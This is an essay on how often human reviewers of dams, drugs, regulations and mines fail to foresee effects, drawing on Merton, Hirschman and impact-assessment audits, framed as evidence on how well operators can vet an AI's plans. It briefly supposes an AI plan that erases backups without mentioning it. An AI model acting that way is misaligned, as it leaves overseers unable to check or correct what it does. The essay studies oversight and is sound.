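# Unanticipated consequences in human review of policies and projects, and what they suggest about approving an AI's plans

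## What it means for a reviewer to miss a consequence

In an advance review, experts examine a plan's likely effects before anyone approves it. Governments do this routinely. Officials study what a dam will do to a river before they grant the permit, read the trial results before a medicine goes on sale, and estimate what a regulation will cost before they issue it. AI safety researchers have proposed something similar for capable AI systems. The AI would write out its plan, and an operator (the person or team that gave it the task) would approve or reject the plan before the AI acts on it.

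If an operator reads an AI's plan, sees nothing wrong with it and approves it, how much protection that gives depends on how often careful people who find no serious problem turn out to have overlooked one. Dams, drugs and regulations offer some evidence, since experts have been approving them for decades and other people have sometimes gone back to check. But the numbers mean little unless we know what the reviewers had to look for and what counts as a miss.

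### How three systems of advance review work

Environmental review begins with officials choosing what to study. In the European Union, they first decide whether a project needs an assessment (screening) and which issues it must cover (scoping), and later examine what the developer has submitted, according to the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). Under the EU directive (text put online by the Government of Slovenia), authorities should consent to a project with likely significant effects only after that assessment. In the United States, the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), or NEPA, as amended to July 2025, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement whenever it can reasonably foresee a significant effect. The statement predicts a project's environmental effects before the agency makes its decision. If the agency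 foresees no significant effect, or does not know whether there will be one, a shorter assessment is usually enough. For a full statement, the agency invites public comment, consults other agencies with relevant expertise, and compares alternatives before deciding. The project's sponsor may draft the statement if the agency evaluates it independently and takes responsibility for the contents.

An effect can be left out of this process before anyone tries to predict it. The U.S. Congress requires agencies to consider only "reasonably foreseeable" effects. An agency deciding which level of review a project needs must do new research only if the research is essential to choosing among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. The environmental impact statement is limited to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, excluding citations and appendices, and the agency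 normally has two years to finish it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and content of a statement. An agency can approve a project despite a harm it has foreseen and recorded, because NEPA is, in the majority's words, a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025).

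Federal rules on how agencies must treat unlikely disasters have changed more than once. Under the 1978 rules, an agency that went ahead without important information about possible harm had to include a worst-case analysis. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality dropped that requirement in a final rule in the Federal Register (1986). Agencies instead had to disclose what they did not know and evaluate improbable catastrophes where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the Council's withdrawal of the whole government-wide set of regulations, including this rule. The law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main working framework now.

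A new drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people, mainly to study dose and acute side effects. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000, runs for one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. Trials of this size reveal common side effects but often miss rare ones. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in the trials, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 26%. Phase 4, with several thousand volunteers, comes after approval.

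FDA's reviewers then weigh benefit against risk. Every drug can do harm, so FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. The reviewers set out the evidence and uncertainties about the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how doctors might manage them. They may approve a drug they know is dangerous, with a warning on the label or restrictions on its use. FDA accepts that some uncertainty is inevitable when it decides, and its first example is how often rare serious reactions occur. Reviewers may also have less evidence in future. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the agency would by default ask for one adequate, well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was FDA's commissioner and Prasad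 headed its centre for biological products. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials had concerns about how the two had developed and announced the policy. Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data, so a company that runs one phase 3 trial instead of two may give the drug to fewer people before approval, which makes it less likely that a rare reaction will be seen by then.

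With regulations, the agency that wants the rule also forecasts its effects. Executive Order 12291 of 1981 set the American pattern. An agency had to judge whether its proposed rule was "major", mainly by whether it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. If so, the agency estimated the rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. It then sent the rule to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, for central review. The 1986 rule that abolished worst-case analysis went through this procedure, according to the Federal Register. The Council judged its own rule not to be major and so wrote no impact analysis, though it prepared an environmental assessment, which found no significant impact. The budget office had no comments on whether the Council had complied with the order. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 but kept both the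 agency's analysis and the central review.

In all three systems, the reviewers work largely from material the party seeking approval supplied. An operator reading an AI's plan would be in the same position.

### Which effects count as a miss

"Unintended" and "unanticipated" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An unintended consequence is an effect that was not the aim of the action, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An unanticipated consequence is an effect, good or bad, that the people who decided on the action did not foresee. Suppose a dam's builders want electricity and build the dam even though they know the reservoir will flood farmland. The loss of the farmland is unintended but anticipated. If a toxic alga that nobody had considered then thrives in the still water, the poisoned water is both unintended and unanticipated. So is the flock of geese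 that starts wintering on the new lake, even though everyone is delighted to have it.

Only unanticipated consequences bear on how well reviewers foresee things. The sociologist Robert K. Merton also used the word "unanticipated" in 1936, when he explained why planners fail to foresee effects. A long list of policies with bad side effects may be mostly evidence about what governments are willing to accept, because they may have foreseen many of those effects and gone ahead anyway.

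Under this definition, a consequence can also be unanticipated when someone other than the reviewers foresaw it. A biologist in another department may have warned about the alga in a memo that never reached the reviewers, or the sponsor may have known about it and left it out. In both cases, the reviewers were no better protected than if nobody had thought of it. The remedies differ, though, because more science would have helped with an effect that nobody knew about but does nothing about a sponsor who keeps quiet.

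Reviewers can get an effect wrong in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal for an operator. A misjudged effect is one that the reviewers listed but got wrong in size, likelihood or direction. An unlisted effect is a real effect that appears nowhere in the review. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Guidance for Proponents* advises companies on checking their predictions once a project has gone ahead, though the agency cautions that the guidance may not reflect current practice. It says companies may need new protective measures if they detect effects that are "unexpected or greater than predicted", a phrase that covers both kinds.

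If an effect is listed but misjudged, somebody is at least watching it. Under the Canadian scheme, a company measures the effects it has selected for checking, compares them with its predictions, and sets thresholds in advance that can trigger extra measures. If the sediment in a river is twice what the company forecast, its instruments have a fair chance of detecting this while there is time to act. An unlisted effect has no prediction or threshold, and probably no instrument to measure it. Similarly, an operator who approved a plan with the note "this may slow the database for an hour" will notice when the slowdown lasts all day. But if the plan also erases the backups without mentioning them, the operator has no reason to check them.

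The line between unlisted effects and misjudged ones is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Suppose the statement for the dam has an entry for "effects on fish", and mercury later builds up in the fish. A generous auditor would call this a listed effect that the reviewers misjudged, and a strict one would call it unlisted. If vague entries count, a reviewer can avoid unlisted effects by writing that various ecological changes may occur. A reasonable test is whether the entry was specific enough for someone to check. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada similarly asks for predictions in verifiable and measurable form. Even with this test, two honest auditors could get different counts from the same statement.

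Reviewers may also anticipate an effect that their review doesn't list. Suppose an agency leaves extra oil drilling out of its study of a railway because the drilling would be a separate project. The officials may still have foreseen the drilling's effects. An auditor who scores the omission as a failure of foresight is measuring what the law required the study to cover rather than what the officials foresaw.

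### What to divide the misses by

In a hypothetical example, the reviewers of a small dam list 20 effects they expect it to have. Ten years later, someone audits the project by comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. Of the 20 listed effects, 18 turned out as predicted, and 2 occurred but the reviewers had misjudged them. Another effect occurred that was not on the list. There are several ways to grade the reviewers on these 21 effects.

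| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the predictions was right? | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| What share of the real effects was missing from the list? | 1 of 21 | about 5% |
| What share of the real effects was missing or misjudged? | 3 of 21 | about 14% |
| What share of approved plans had at least one unlisted effect? | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All of these figures are correct, though the agency will presumably want to quote the first and the dam's opponents the last. The first is a share of the predictions made, so it leaves out any effect that nobody predicted. Reviewers could score 100% on it and still have overlooked the effect that ruined the valley. A miss rate can be the share of actual effects that the review failed to foresee, or the share of approved plans that had such an effect, and the figure means little until the reader knows which.

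The miss rate per plan depends on the miss rate per effect and the number of effects. If each real effect has a chance *q* of being left off the list, independently of the others, and a plan has *n* real effects, then the share of plans with at least one unlisted effect is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* at 1 in 21, as for the dam, that share is about 22% for plans with 5 real effects, 64% for plans with 21, and over 99% for plans with 100. Misses are unlikely to be independent in practice. A hurried team or an unfamiliar river will cause several at once, and for the same average miss rate, this clustering lowers the share of plans affected. Even so, reviewers who miss very few effects can still miss at least one in a large share of plans if the plans are big enough.

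Neither rate accounts for severity. The one unlisted effect might be the geese or a landslide, so an operator who wants to know about serious harm needs an audit that separates minor effects from serious ones.

Any such rate also differs from the protection that the operator asked about. Suppose 10 plans in 100 contain a serious hidden harm, and the reviewer spots and rejects half of those and approves everything else. Then 5 of the 95 approved plans are harmful, or about 5.3%, compared with 10% without review. If the reviewer spots 9 of the 10, the figure falls to 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. An audit of approved projects can measure the 5 in 95 but not the original 10 in 100, because the rejected projects aren't built and no one can observe what they would have done. A low rate of misses among approved plans may therefore mean that the reviewers were good at spotting harm, or only that most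 of the plans were harmless to begin with.

The count of misses can be too high or too low. It is too low when nobody looked for them. Canadian follow-up covers only chosen components of the environment, such as fish habitat. The company proposes components based on how significant and how uncertain the predicted effects are, and whether another regulator may be responsible for them. It grades the accuracy of its own predictions as high, moderate or low, and gives a reason if it cannot verify one. Checking can stop once the predictions have held up consistently for a period. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada includes a fictional sample report in which the length distribution of a fish species is 10% above its natural range. The report grades the prediction "moderate" and attributes the excess to one-time stresses that probably had nothing to do with the project. That may well be right,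 but a real effect of the project could be left out of the record in the same way. A program built to check listed predictions will also find unlisted effects mainly by luck, so an audit may report none only because nobody had a reason to look.

The opposite error is common where the count relies on official announcements. Researchers who study drugs after approval often count postmarket safety events, meaning withdrawals for safety, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and safety communications from the regulator. Some of these events reveal a harm that nobody had listed, but others concern a risk that was on the label from the first day. Suppose a drug goes on sale with liver injury among its ordinary warnings, and three years later the regulator moves the warning into a box. If new reports showed the injury to be more frequent than the trials had suggested,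 the reviewers misjudged a listed effect. If the regulator decided that doctors were not taking the warning seriously enough, the reviewers may have misjudged nothing. The FDA distinguishes these situations when it considers whether to ask for a study after approval. The study's purpose may be to assess a known serious risk, to follow up a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected one. A tally of new boxed warnings combines these situations, and separating them requires checking what information the reviewers had when they approved the drug.

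## Why planners fail to foresee effects: the sociological theory

A review protects people only from effects that the planners missed and the reviewers caught, so it matters why planners miss things. The standard account is still Robert Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Writers from Machiavelli to Max Weber had touched on the problem before him. But according to the historian Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit*, Merton thought that their different vocabularies had hidden the fact that they were discussing the same thing, and that nobody had analysed it systematically.

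### What Merton set out to explain

Merton defined purposive action as conduct in which someone has a motive and chooses between alternatives. This includes a parliament passing a law or a family moving house, but excludes reflexes such as sneezing. The purpose may be hazy, and the person need not be rational. Merton also warned against judging rationality by results. Someone who picks the option with the best odds on the available evidence has acted rationally even if it fails, and success doesn't make a hunch rational. By the same reasoning, one bad outcome doesn't show that a review was careless.

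Strictly speaking, the consequences of an action are the things that would not have happened without it, but these are often hard to identify. Merton asked how far Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was responsible for the spread of organized crime. Gangs sold a great deal of illegal liquor, but American cities were also growing, and nobody could observe the same years without the ban. An auditor who finds fewer fish below a dam has the same difficulty if the river also warmed over the decade. Someone has to show that the project caused an effect before anyone can blame the reviewers for missing it.

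It can also be hard to establish what people intended, because they may claim afterwards that they meant the result all along, like the horseman in Merton's paper who falls off his horse and says he was simply dismounting. Merton thought organizations were easier to study than individuals in this respect, because they usually have to state their aims and procedures, though not always truthfully. Officials write an environmental impact statement, for example, before they know how the project will turn out, so they can't later claim to have predicted an effect that it doesn't mention.

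### The causes he listed

The most obvious cause is the limit of existing knowledge. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930 could not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer, because chemists did not work out the reaction until the 1970s. Merton also stressed that in human affairs the same act can have a range of results, and even someone who knows the range and the odds can't tell which result will follow this time. Planners learn from past cases by treating them as alike, but every case is somewhat different, and a difference they ignored may change the result.

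It is also sensible to leave some things unknown, because finding them out takes time and energy that people need for other purposes, and some decisions can't wait. Merton pointed out that an economy couldn't function if everyone in it worked as a social engineer. The page limits and deadlines on American environmental reviews are a compromise between learning more about a project's effects and leaving time for other work and urgent decisions.

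The next cause, error, differs in that the planner could have avoided it with the knowledge available. People can misread the present situation, draw the wrong inference about the future, choose the wrong action or carry out the right one badly. Merton paid particular attention to habit. Suppose a transport official widens a road, sees the congestion disappear, and does the same to every busy road for the next twenty years. Because widening worked before, the official no longer asks whether the next road is different. Merton also counted neglect of part of the situation as error, whether it came from ordinary lack of thoroughness or an obsessive refusal to look.

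Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" occurs when people care so much about an immediate result that they don't consider other effects, though they may study the result they want carefully. His examples include couples who practise birth control to save money. They have thought about the household budget, but they are also changing what it is like to grow up in their family and, if enough couples do it, how fast the population grows. Muller describes the planner here both as purposefully ignoring other effects and as inattentive to them, which are not quite the same. A minister who suspects a side effect and tells the staff not to investigate it has, to some extent, anticipated it, unlike one who never thinks of it.

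Basic values can also lead people to ignore consequences, because they feel bound to act whatever follows. Merton took his example from Weber's study of Protestantism. The Puritans worked hard and consumed little because they believed God required it. This made them rich, and their wealth undermined their asceticism.

Finally, a prediction about people can change what it predicts once they hear it, whereas a forecast of the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. Merton argued that Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer encouraged them to organize and bargain collectively, which slowed or stopped the process. Muller gives the older example of Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy them. They repented, and the city survived.

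Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, found that later sociologists responded to this list mostly without reference to one another. Some accepted it, while others extended it, absorbed it into their own schemes, changed its subject or replaced it with another author's list. Even the number of causes is unsettled. Mica refers to five but names six, because she lists complexity separately from ignorance.

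### Which causes a second reader removes

Of all Merton's causes, the planner's interest is the one that a competent reviewer with no stake in the project is best placed to correct. A reviewer who gains nothing from a dam's electricity can more easily consider its effects on fish. But the reviewer can correct the planner's bias only in the material the planner hands over. If the planner was so preoccupied with electricity that nobody surveyed the riverbed, the reviewer has to notice that the statement contains no survey. Reviewers also have immediate interests of their own, such as clearing a backlog or keeping on good terms with the people whose work they check.

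A reviewer can catch what planners overlook because of their basic values only if the reviewer holds different values. A temperance campaigner asked to review Prohibition in 1919 would probably have overlooked the same questions as its drafters, and a check for financial conflicts of interest would not have revealed this bias.

Review catches some kinds of error better than others. A fresh reader has a fair chance of catching a slip in the arithmetic or an overlooked tributary. Errors that come from professional habit are harder to catch, because the people qualified to review a dam have usually spent their careers on dams and learned the same habits. Mistakes in carrying out the plan happen after approval, so a reviewer can only point out which steps would be easy to get wrong.

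Consulting more people can make up for a planner's ignorance, but only if one of them knows what the planner doesn't. A toxicologist can tell a dam engineer about algae, so an agency has good reason to consult outside specialists. Suppose a dam's planners miss 30 of its effects, of which 10 were unforeseeable by anyone and 20 could have been found. If each reviewer, working separately, finds half of the findable effects that remain, one reviewer reduces the omissions from 30 to 20, two reduce them to 15, and five to about 10.6. Even a hundred reviewers would leave 10. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to overlook the same effects.

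Publishing a review can change people's behaviour and make its predictions wrong. If a draft statement names the valley that a reservoir will flood, landowners may put up cheap buildings there to collect compensation, and the project will cost more than the statement says. If reviewers predict that the turbines will kill migrating salmon, the developer may add a fish ladder, and the salmon may survive. An auditor who compares only the prediction with the outcome will then count a useful warning as a mistake.

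### Effects that officials foresaw and accepted

In *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), Frank de Zwart argued that social scientists have largely replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended". This obscures effects that people foresaw, did not want and accepted anyway. If a government knew about a harm and went ahead, the useful question is why it thought the harm worth accepting. Someone who takes "unintended" to mean "unforeseen" will instead ask why nobody knew.

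The substitution of "unintended" for "unanticipated" is easy to find. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on unintended consequences credits Merton with the first and most complete analysis of that concept, then gives the title of his paper, which uses "unanticipated" instead. The entry also cites the French economist Bastiat's rule that a good economist considers the effects that "must be foreseen". A government that has listened to such an economist has anticipated those effects, even if it intends none of them. Merton himself added to the confusion when he later divided the effects of institutions into manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognize, and latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognize. An effect that they recognize but do not intend fits neither definition.

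One of de Zwart's policy examples is China's one-child rule, which people often blame for leaving the country with too many boys. The limit officially began in 1979, though the state had enforced birth limits since the early 1970s (White, *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*). Chinese censuses recorded about 108 boys born for every 100 girls in the early 1980s and about 117 in 2000. The normal figure is around 105.

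In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee published an open letter asking members to have only one child. The Committee acknowledged that some comrades feared an ageing population, a shortage of workers and an excess of males. It answered that some of these worries rested on misunderstandings and that the country could solve the other problems. It also told people to overcome their old-fashioned preference for sons. The leaders had therefore identified the sex imbalance as a possible effect, but they wrongly expected it to be manageable.

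De Zwart's category fits the later decisions better. In 1983 officials still publicly said that the sex ratio among infants was normal. But by the middle of the decade an official newspaper had acknowledged that some parents were killing baby girls, and in 1986 the government began a campaign to tighten enforcement in the countryside, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Tightening Rural Population Control Program* reported. Officials who tightened the rule then could no longer claim ignorance of this effect. De Zwart's distinction therefore holds up, but whether officials foresaw and accepted the effect depends on the decision.

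Many of the missing girls were aborted after ultrasound scans, which became widely available in China only during the 1980s. The letter did not mention scans, so a strict auditor could say that it listed the imbalance but not the main mechanism. Merton's problem of attribution also applies, because some of the Chinese imbalance would presumably have appeared without the policy. South Korea had no one-child rule, but its ratio had reached about 116 by 1990.

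### Hirschman's objection

People who talk about unforeseen effects often have a political purpose. The economist Hirschman argued in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and at greater length in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), that opponents of reform have relied on the same three arguments since the French Revolution. They say that a reform will make the problem worse (perversity), make no difference (futility), or endanger something valuable that society already has (jeopardy). Opponents used the perversity argument against universal suffrage and later against the welfare state, which they said would increase poverty by discouraging work.

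Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist, but he thought them much rarer than people claim. In passages collected in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022), he suggested that people like to argue that a policy will backfire because it makes them look perceptive and everyone else naive. He also pointed out that many unintended effects are welcome. Even a real perverse effect may cancel only part of the benefit. Sunstein's footnote on seat belts shows how easily people exaggerate perverse effects. Critics said that requiring seat belts would increase deaths, because drivers who felt safer would drive more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman, after whom this effect is named, found only that it offset the benefit.

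*From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) reports another of Hirschman's replies, which bears directly on advance review. Governments make policy in repeated small steps, he said, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse tendency and correcting it. That is reasonable for a tax rate or a benefit rule. It is less reassuring when the effect is irreversible or when nobody is measuring it, and unlisted effects usually go unmeasured.

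Hirschman's critics answered that he had classified the arguments without refuting them. In The Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996), David Gordon observed that an opponent who accepts a reform's aims can say little against it except that it won't achieve them or will cost too much. The same objections therefore keep returning, and their age is not evidence for or against them. Hirschman had by then conceded that finding one of his three arguments in a debate does not refute it. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, held that people find the perversity argument persuasive only where experience gives them grounds to fear the effect.

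Sunstein takes a similar view and asks for tests. One of his examples is automatic enrollment in American workplace pensions. The policy gets more people saving, but the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that it can reduce total savings, because many employers set the default contribution at only 3% of pay and workers tend to stay at the default. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 equally paid workers would join on their own and save 7% of their pay, which is 4.2% of the payroll. If the employer enrolls 95 workers and they all stay at 3%, total savings fall to 2.85% of the payroll. If most of the original 60 still choose 7%, total savings rise. Whether the policy backfires depends on how many people stay at the default, which an analyst can find out.

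Faust finds that since the 1990s American politicians have increasingly called perverse effects "unintended consequences". The phrase appeared over a thousand times in public statements in each of the Congresses of 2007–2008 and 2009–2010, compared with fewer than a hundred per Congress up to the 1990s. Both parties used it, though she thinks conservatives and business representatives used it most consistently, against progressive reforms. In one hearing, a senator said that the unintended consequences of a higher minimum wage were "obviously" fewer entry-level jobs. When a senator says this before a vote, the people voting have at least heard the prediction. Faust accepts that such a prediction may be right, but says its value depends largely on evidence about the particular policy. These speeches are close to useless for counting failures of foresight, because they are forecasts, many of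 them about bills that never became law, and a forecast that came true would show that somebody foresaw the effect.

Hirschman also saw what happens when reformers take the warnings seriously. In an essay for The American Prospect, he described a memorandum on a plan to deduct child support automatically from absent fathers' wages. *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (Hirschman, 1993) identifies its author as the economist Robert Reischauer, who tried to list every conceivable repercussion. Fathers might press women to have abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought the list was worth having. But being able to imagine an effect is little evidence that it is likely, and he warned that reformers could end up paralysed by imaginary fears. Even the most thorough search, he wrote, will miss some harms that appear only as events unfold.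 This disturbed him less than it might seem to warrant, because people are just as bad at foreseeing the remedies they will devise. Like Merton, he thought the search should stop when looking further is no longer likely to be worth the effort.

### The missing frequency

None of this shows how often planners or reviewers miss something important. Merton came closest when he called error perhaps as pervasive as ignorance, but he counted neither. He chose his examples because the outcomes were surprising, so they can't show what share of all plans turn out that way. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it, makes such examples even harder to judge. Merton drew no general conclusion about whether social planning works. Hirschman claimed that perverse effects are rarer than their enthusiasts suppose, but neither he nor the enthusiasts had a count to support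 their view. To settle the question, someone would have to audit plans chosen without regard to how they turned out.

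## Audits of environmental impact assessments

Environmental assessment comes closest to supplying such audits. Environmental impact statements are dated and public, so researchers can check the predictions against the finished dam or mine. They seldom do, partly because the effects take years to appear and often nobody kept the data. The few audits that exist seem to contradict one another. Researchers who checked long lists of predictions found few that were clearly wrong and hardly any effects that nobody had listed, but those who checked one important prediction across many projects, such as whether a mine would pollute the water, found that it was often wrong.

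### Long lists of predictions

In the first ten years of NEPA, 75 American agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements. Paul Culhane reported an early attempt to check some of them in a chapter of Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). He drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 whose projects his teams could visit. He aimed for similar numbers of water projects, highways, public-land plans, buildings and energy plants, grouped in ten areas to reduce travel. The 29 are therefore not a random sample but, unlike Merton's examples, they weren't chosen for their surprising outcomes.

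The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, or about 38 each. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. When the writers rated an effect's significance, they called it insignificant seven times as often as significant. Classifying the forecasts also took judgment, and when one investigator independently recoded 288 of them, 11.5% of the new codes differed from the old ones.

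Culhane's teams then compared a selection of these forecasts with what had happened. They relied on data that agencies already held and did no monitoring of their own. They also interviewed 120 people who knew the projects, partly to ask about significant effects that the writers had not anticipated. They rated 239 effects. They had adequate measurements for only 53% of these, and judged the rest from interviews, documents or simple facts such as whether an agency had taken a promised precaution.

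| How the effect compared with the forecast | Effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 65 | 27% |
| Complicated, but arguably as forecast | 4 | 2% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| No effect forecast and none clear, or obvious from the plan, or not yet due | 21 | 9% |
| Larger or smaller than forecast | 35 | 15% |
| Some effect forecast, none clear | 18 | 8% |
| Disputed, spurious, or complicated and essentially wrong | 9 | 4% |
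| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |
| So understated that it hardly counted as anticipated | 5 | 2% |
| Unanticipated | 3 | 1% |

The forecast for Paint Creek Dam in Ohio was one of those that closely matched the outcome. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built the dam, expected the reservoir to separate into layers in warm months and the bottom layer to lose its oxygen. Years of regular readings show that both happened.

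The forecast for Shepard Park, a group of apartment buildings in St. Paul, Minnesota, passed because it was vague. The statement said that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the extra pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once had almost 600, so its enrollment could have fallen or doubled without contradicting the forecast. Culhane thought the remark perfectly sensible, and it probably was, but it is almost no evidence of the writers' foresight. Nearly as many forecasts passed because they were vague as because they were close to what happened.

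Only 15 forecasts were flatly wrong. One concerned Newington Forest, a housing development in Virginia just north of a police firing range. Its impact statement included the claim that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, inaccurate shooting by a group of military police sent a few dozen bullets into several houses and yards. The statement had therefore listed the danger but misjudged it.

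The interviews revealed only three unlisted effects. Two were minor and welcome. The third was harmful: dredging in the harbour at Tacoma, Washington, put toxic material back into the water. Of the five effects that the writers had badly understated, four were harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these harms in its comments on the statement, but the Corps, which was making the decision, flatly denied it and went ahead.

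The miss rate should be calculated from the number of projects rather than the 239 forecasts, because the teams asked their informants about whole projects but checked only a selection of the forecasts. The three reported unlisted effects occurred in at most 3 of the 29 projects (10%), and only one project (3%) had a harmful one.

Forecasts of controversial effects were less accurate than average. When Culhane converted his ratings to a scale from 1 to 4, forecasts averaged 2.80 overall and 2.29 for controversial effects. He rated none of the controversial forecasts as close. An official deciding whether to approve a project probably cares more about these forecasts than about the noise forecast.

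British researchers got similar results from a larger set. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions about 28 projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the documents. They could audit 488 predictions and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because of missing data, vague predictions or the timing of the predicted effects. They found only six impacts that the statements had not predicted.

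The 79% covers only the predictions that the auditors could check. Of all 865 predictions, they confirmed 44%, found 12% inaccurate, and could not check the other 44%. Overall accuracy was therefore somewhere between 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, and 88%, if every one was right. I expect the true figure is well inside that range, but the audit doesn't show where.

*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) avoided vague predictions by using only those that were quantified and testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Accuracy here seems to mean the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger, so a forecast of 100 tonnes of sediment would score 40% if the river received 250. The 44% is not the share of predictions that were right, so it doesn't conflict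 with the British 79%.

Buckley also found that predictions were less accurate when the impact turned out worse than expected. Their accuracy averaged 33%, compared with 53% when the impact was as severe as predicted or milder. Part of this gap arises because the second group includes forecasts that were exactly right. The two averages combine to 44% only if between 40% and 50% of the predictions understated the impact, so the forecasters were not erring mainly on the side of caution.

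### Predictions that a project depends on

Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, asked the narrower question of whether American metal mines had kept the surrounding water as clean as their environmental impact statements predicted. The main danger is often acid drainage. Rock that contains sulphides can produce acid when mining exposes it to air and rain, and the acid dissolves metals and carries them into streams and groundwater.

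Earthworks, a non-profit that works to protect communities and the environment from the harm done by mining, published the study with support from the Wilburforce Foundation. Kuipers is a mining engineer and Maest a geochemist, and they sent drafts to regulators and industry consultants for comment. They took the water measurements mostly from state agencies and later impact statements, so a reader who suspects bias could check them.

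They identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 were subject to NEPA. They spent about 16 months collecting the documents and obtained them for 71 mines. They chose 25 of these for detailed study, looking for a range of locations, metals and geology, and for water records they could get easily. Choosing mines with accessible records could bias the result, since a mine that pollutes a river may attract more measurements than one that doesn't. But the 25 resembled the 71 in most respects, and a smaller share of them had a high potential for acid drainage.

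Mining had caused surface water or groundwater to exceed legal standards at 19 of the 25 mines, or 76%. Water at another two mines also exceeded the standards, but it may have been poor before mining began. If all 46 of the mines that were reviewed but not studied in detail had stayed within the standards, which is unrealistic, the share would be 19 of 71, or 27%. Even that would be a poor record, because nearly all the assessments had predicted acceptable water.

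Those predictions depended on mitigation, meaning measures to prevent or reduce the harm, such as a liner under a waste heap or a plant to treat the runoff. Many statements estimated the impact both without mitigation and with it, and the estimates without it were more accurate. Of the 15 mines that polluted surface water beyond the standards, 11 had statements that predicted low impacts with mitigation, but only 4 had statements that predicted low impacts without it. The results for groundwater were similar, at 10 of 13 mines with mitigation and 2 of 13 without.

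Kuipers and colleagues traced the causes at each mine, and some mines had several. Mitigation failed at 16 mines, nine of which had leaking liners, collapsed embankments or spills of tailings, the finely ground waste left after processing. At 11 mines the geologists had misunderstood the rock, often because they tested too few samples or the wrong ones. At six they had misjudged how water moved through the site or how much there would be.

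The impact statements for these mines considered water pollution, but the writers misjudged it by assuming that their precautions would work. They also had little choice about what to predict, because with few exceptions an agency could not have approved a mine whose statement forecast pollution above the standards. When projects need a particular forecast to be approved, most approved projects will have that forecast whether or not it is true.

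Forecasts of a project's benefits are subject to the same pressure. The Corps deepened a channel in Massachusetts in the 1970s, and the main economic case for the work was the savings from letting larger tankers use it. The power station that received most of the deep-draft ships closed at about the time the channel was finished, and the number of these ships then fell from 30–50 to 15–25. Of the 65 economic effects that Culhane rated, 20 were smaller than forecast or too small to see, and 5 were larger.

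*Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited the economic benefits that companies had predicted for coal mines in British Columbia. The study centres on three mines run by Conuma, according to a local news report, Tumbler RidgeLines' *Environmental Impact Assessments not living up to promise, says study* (2023). Collard and colleagues examined benefits because officials often approve a mine on the grounds that its jobs and taxes outweigh the damage. If the jobs and taxes don't appear, the officials have misjudged the trade-off even if they predicted every harm correctly.

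### Predictions that could not rank the risks

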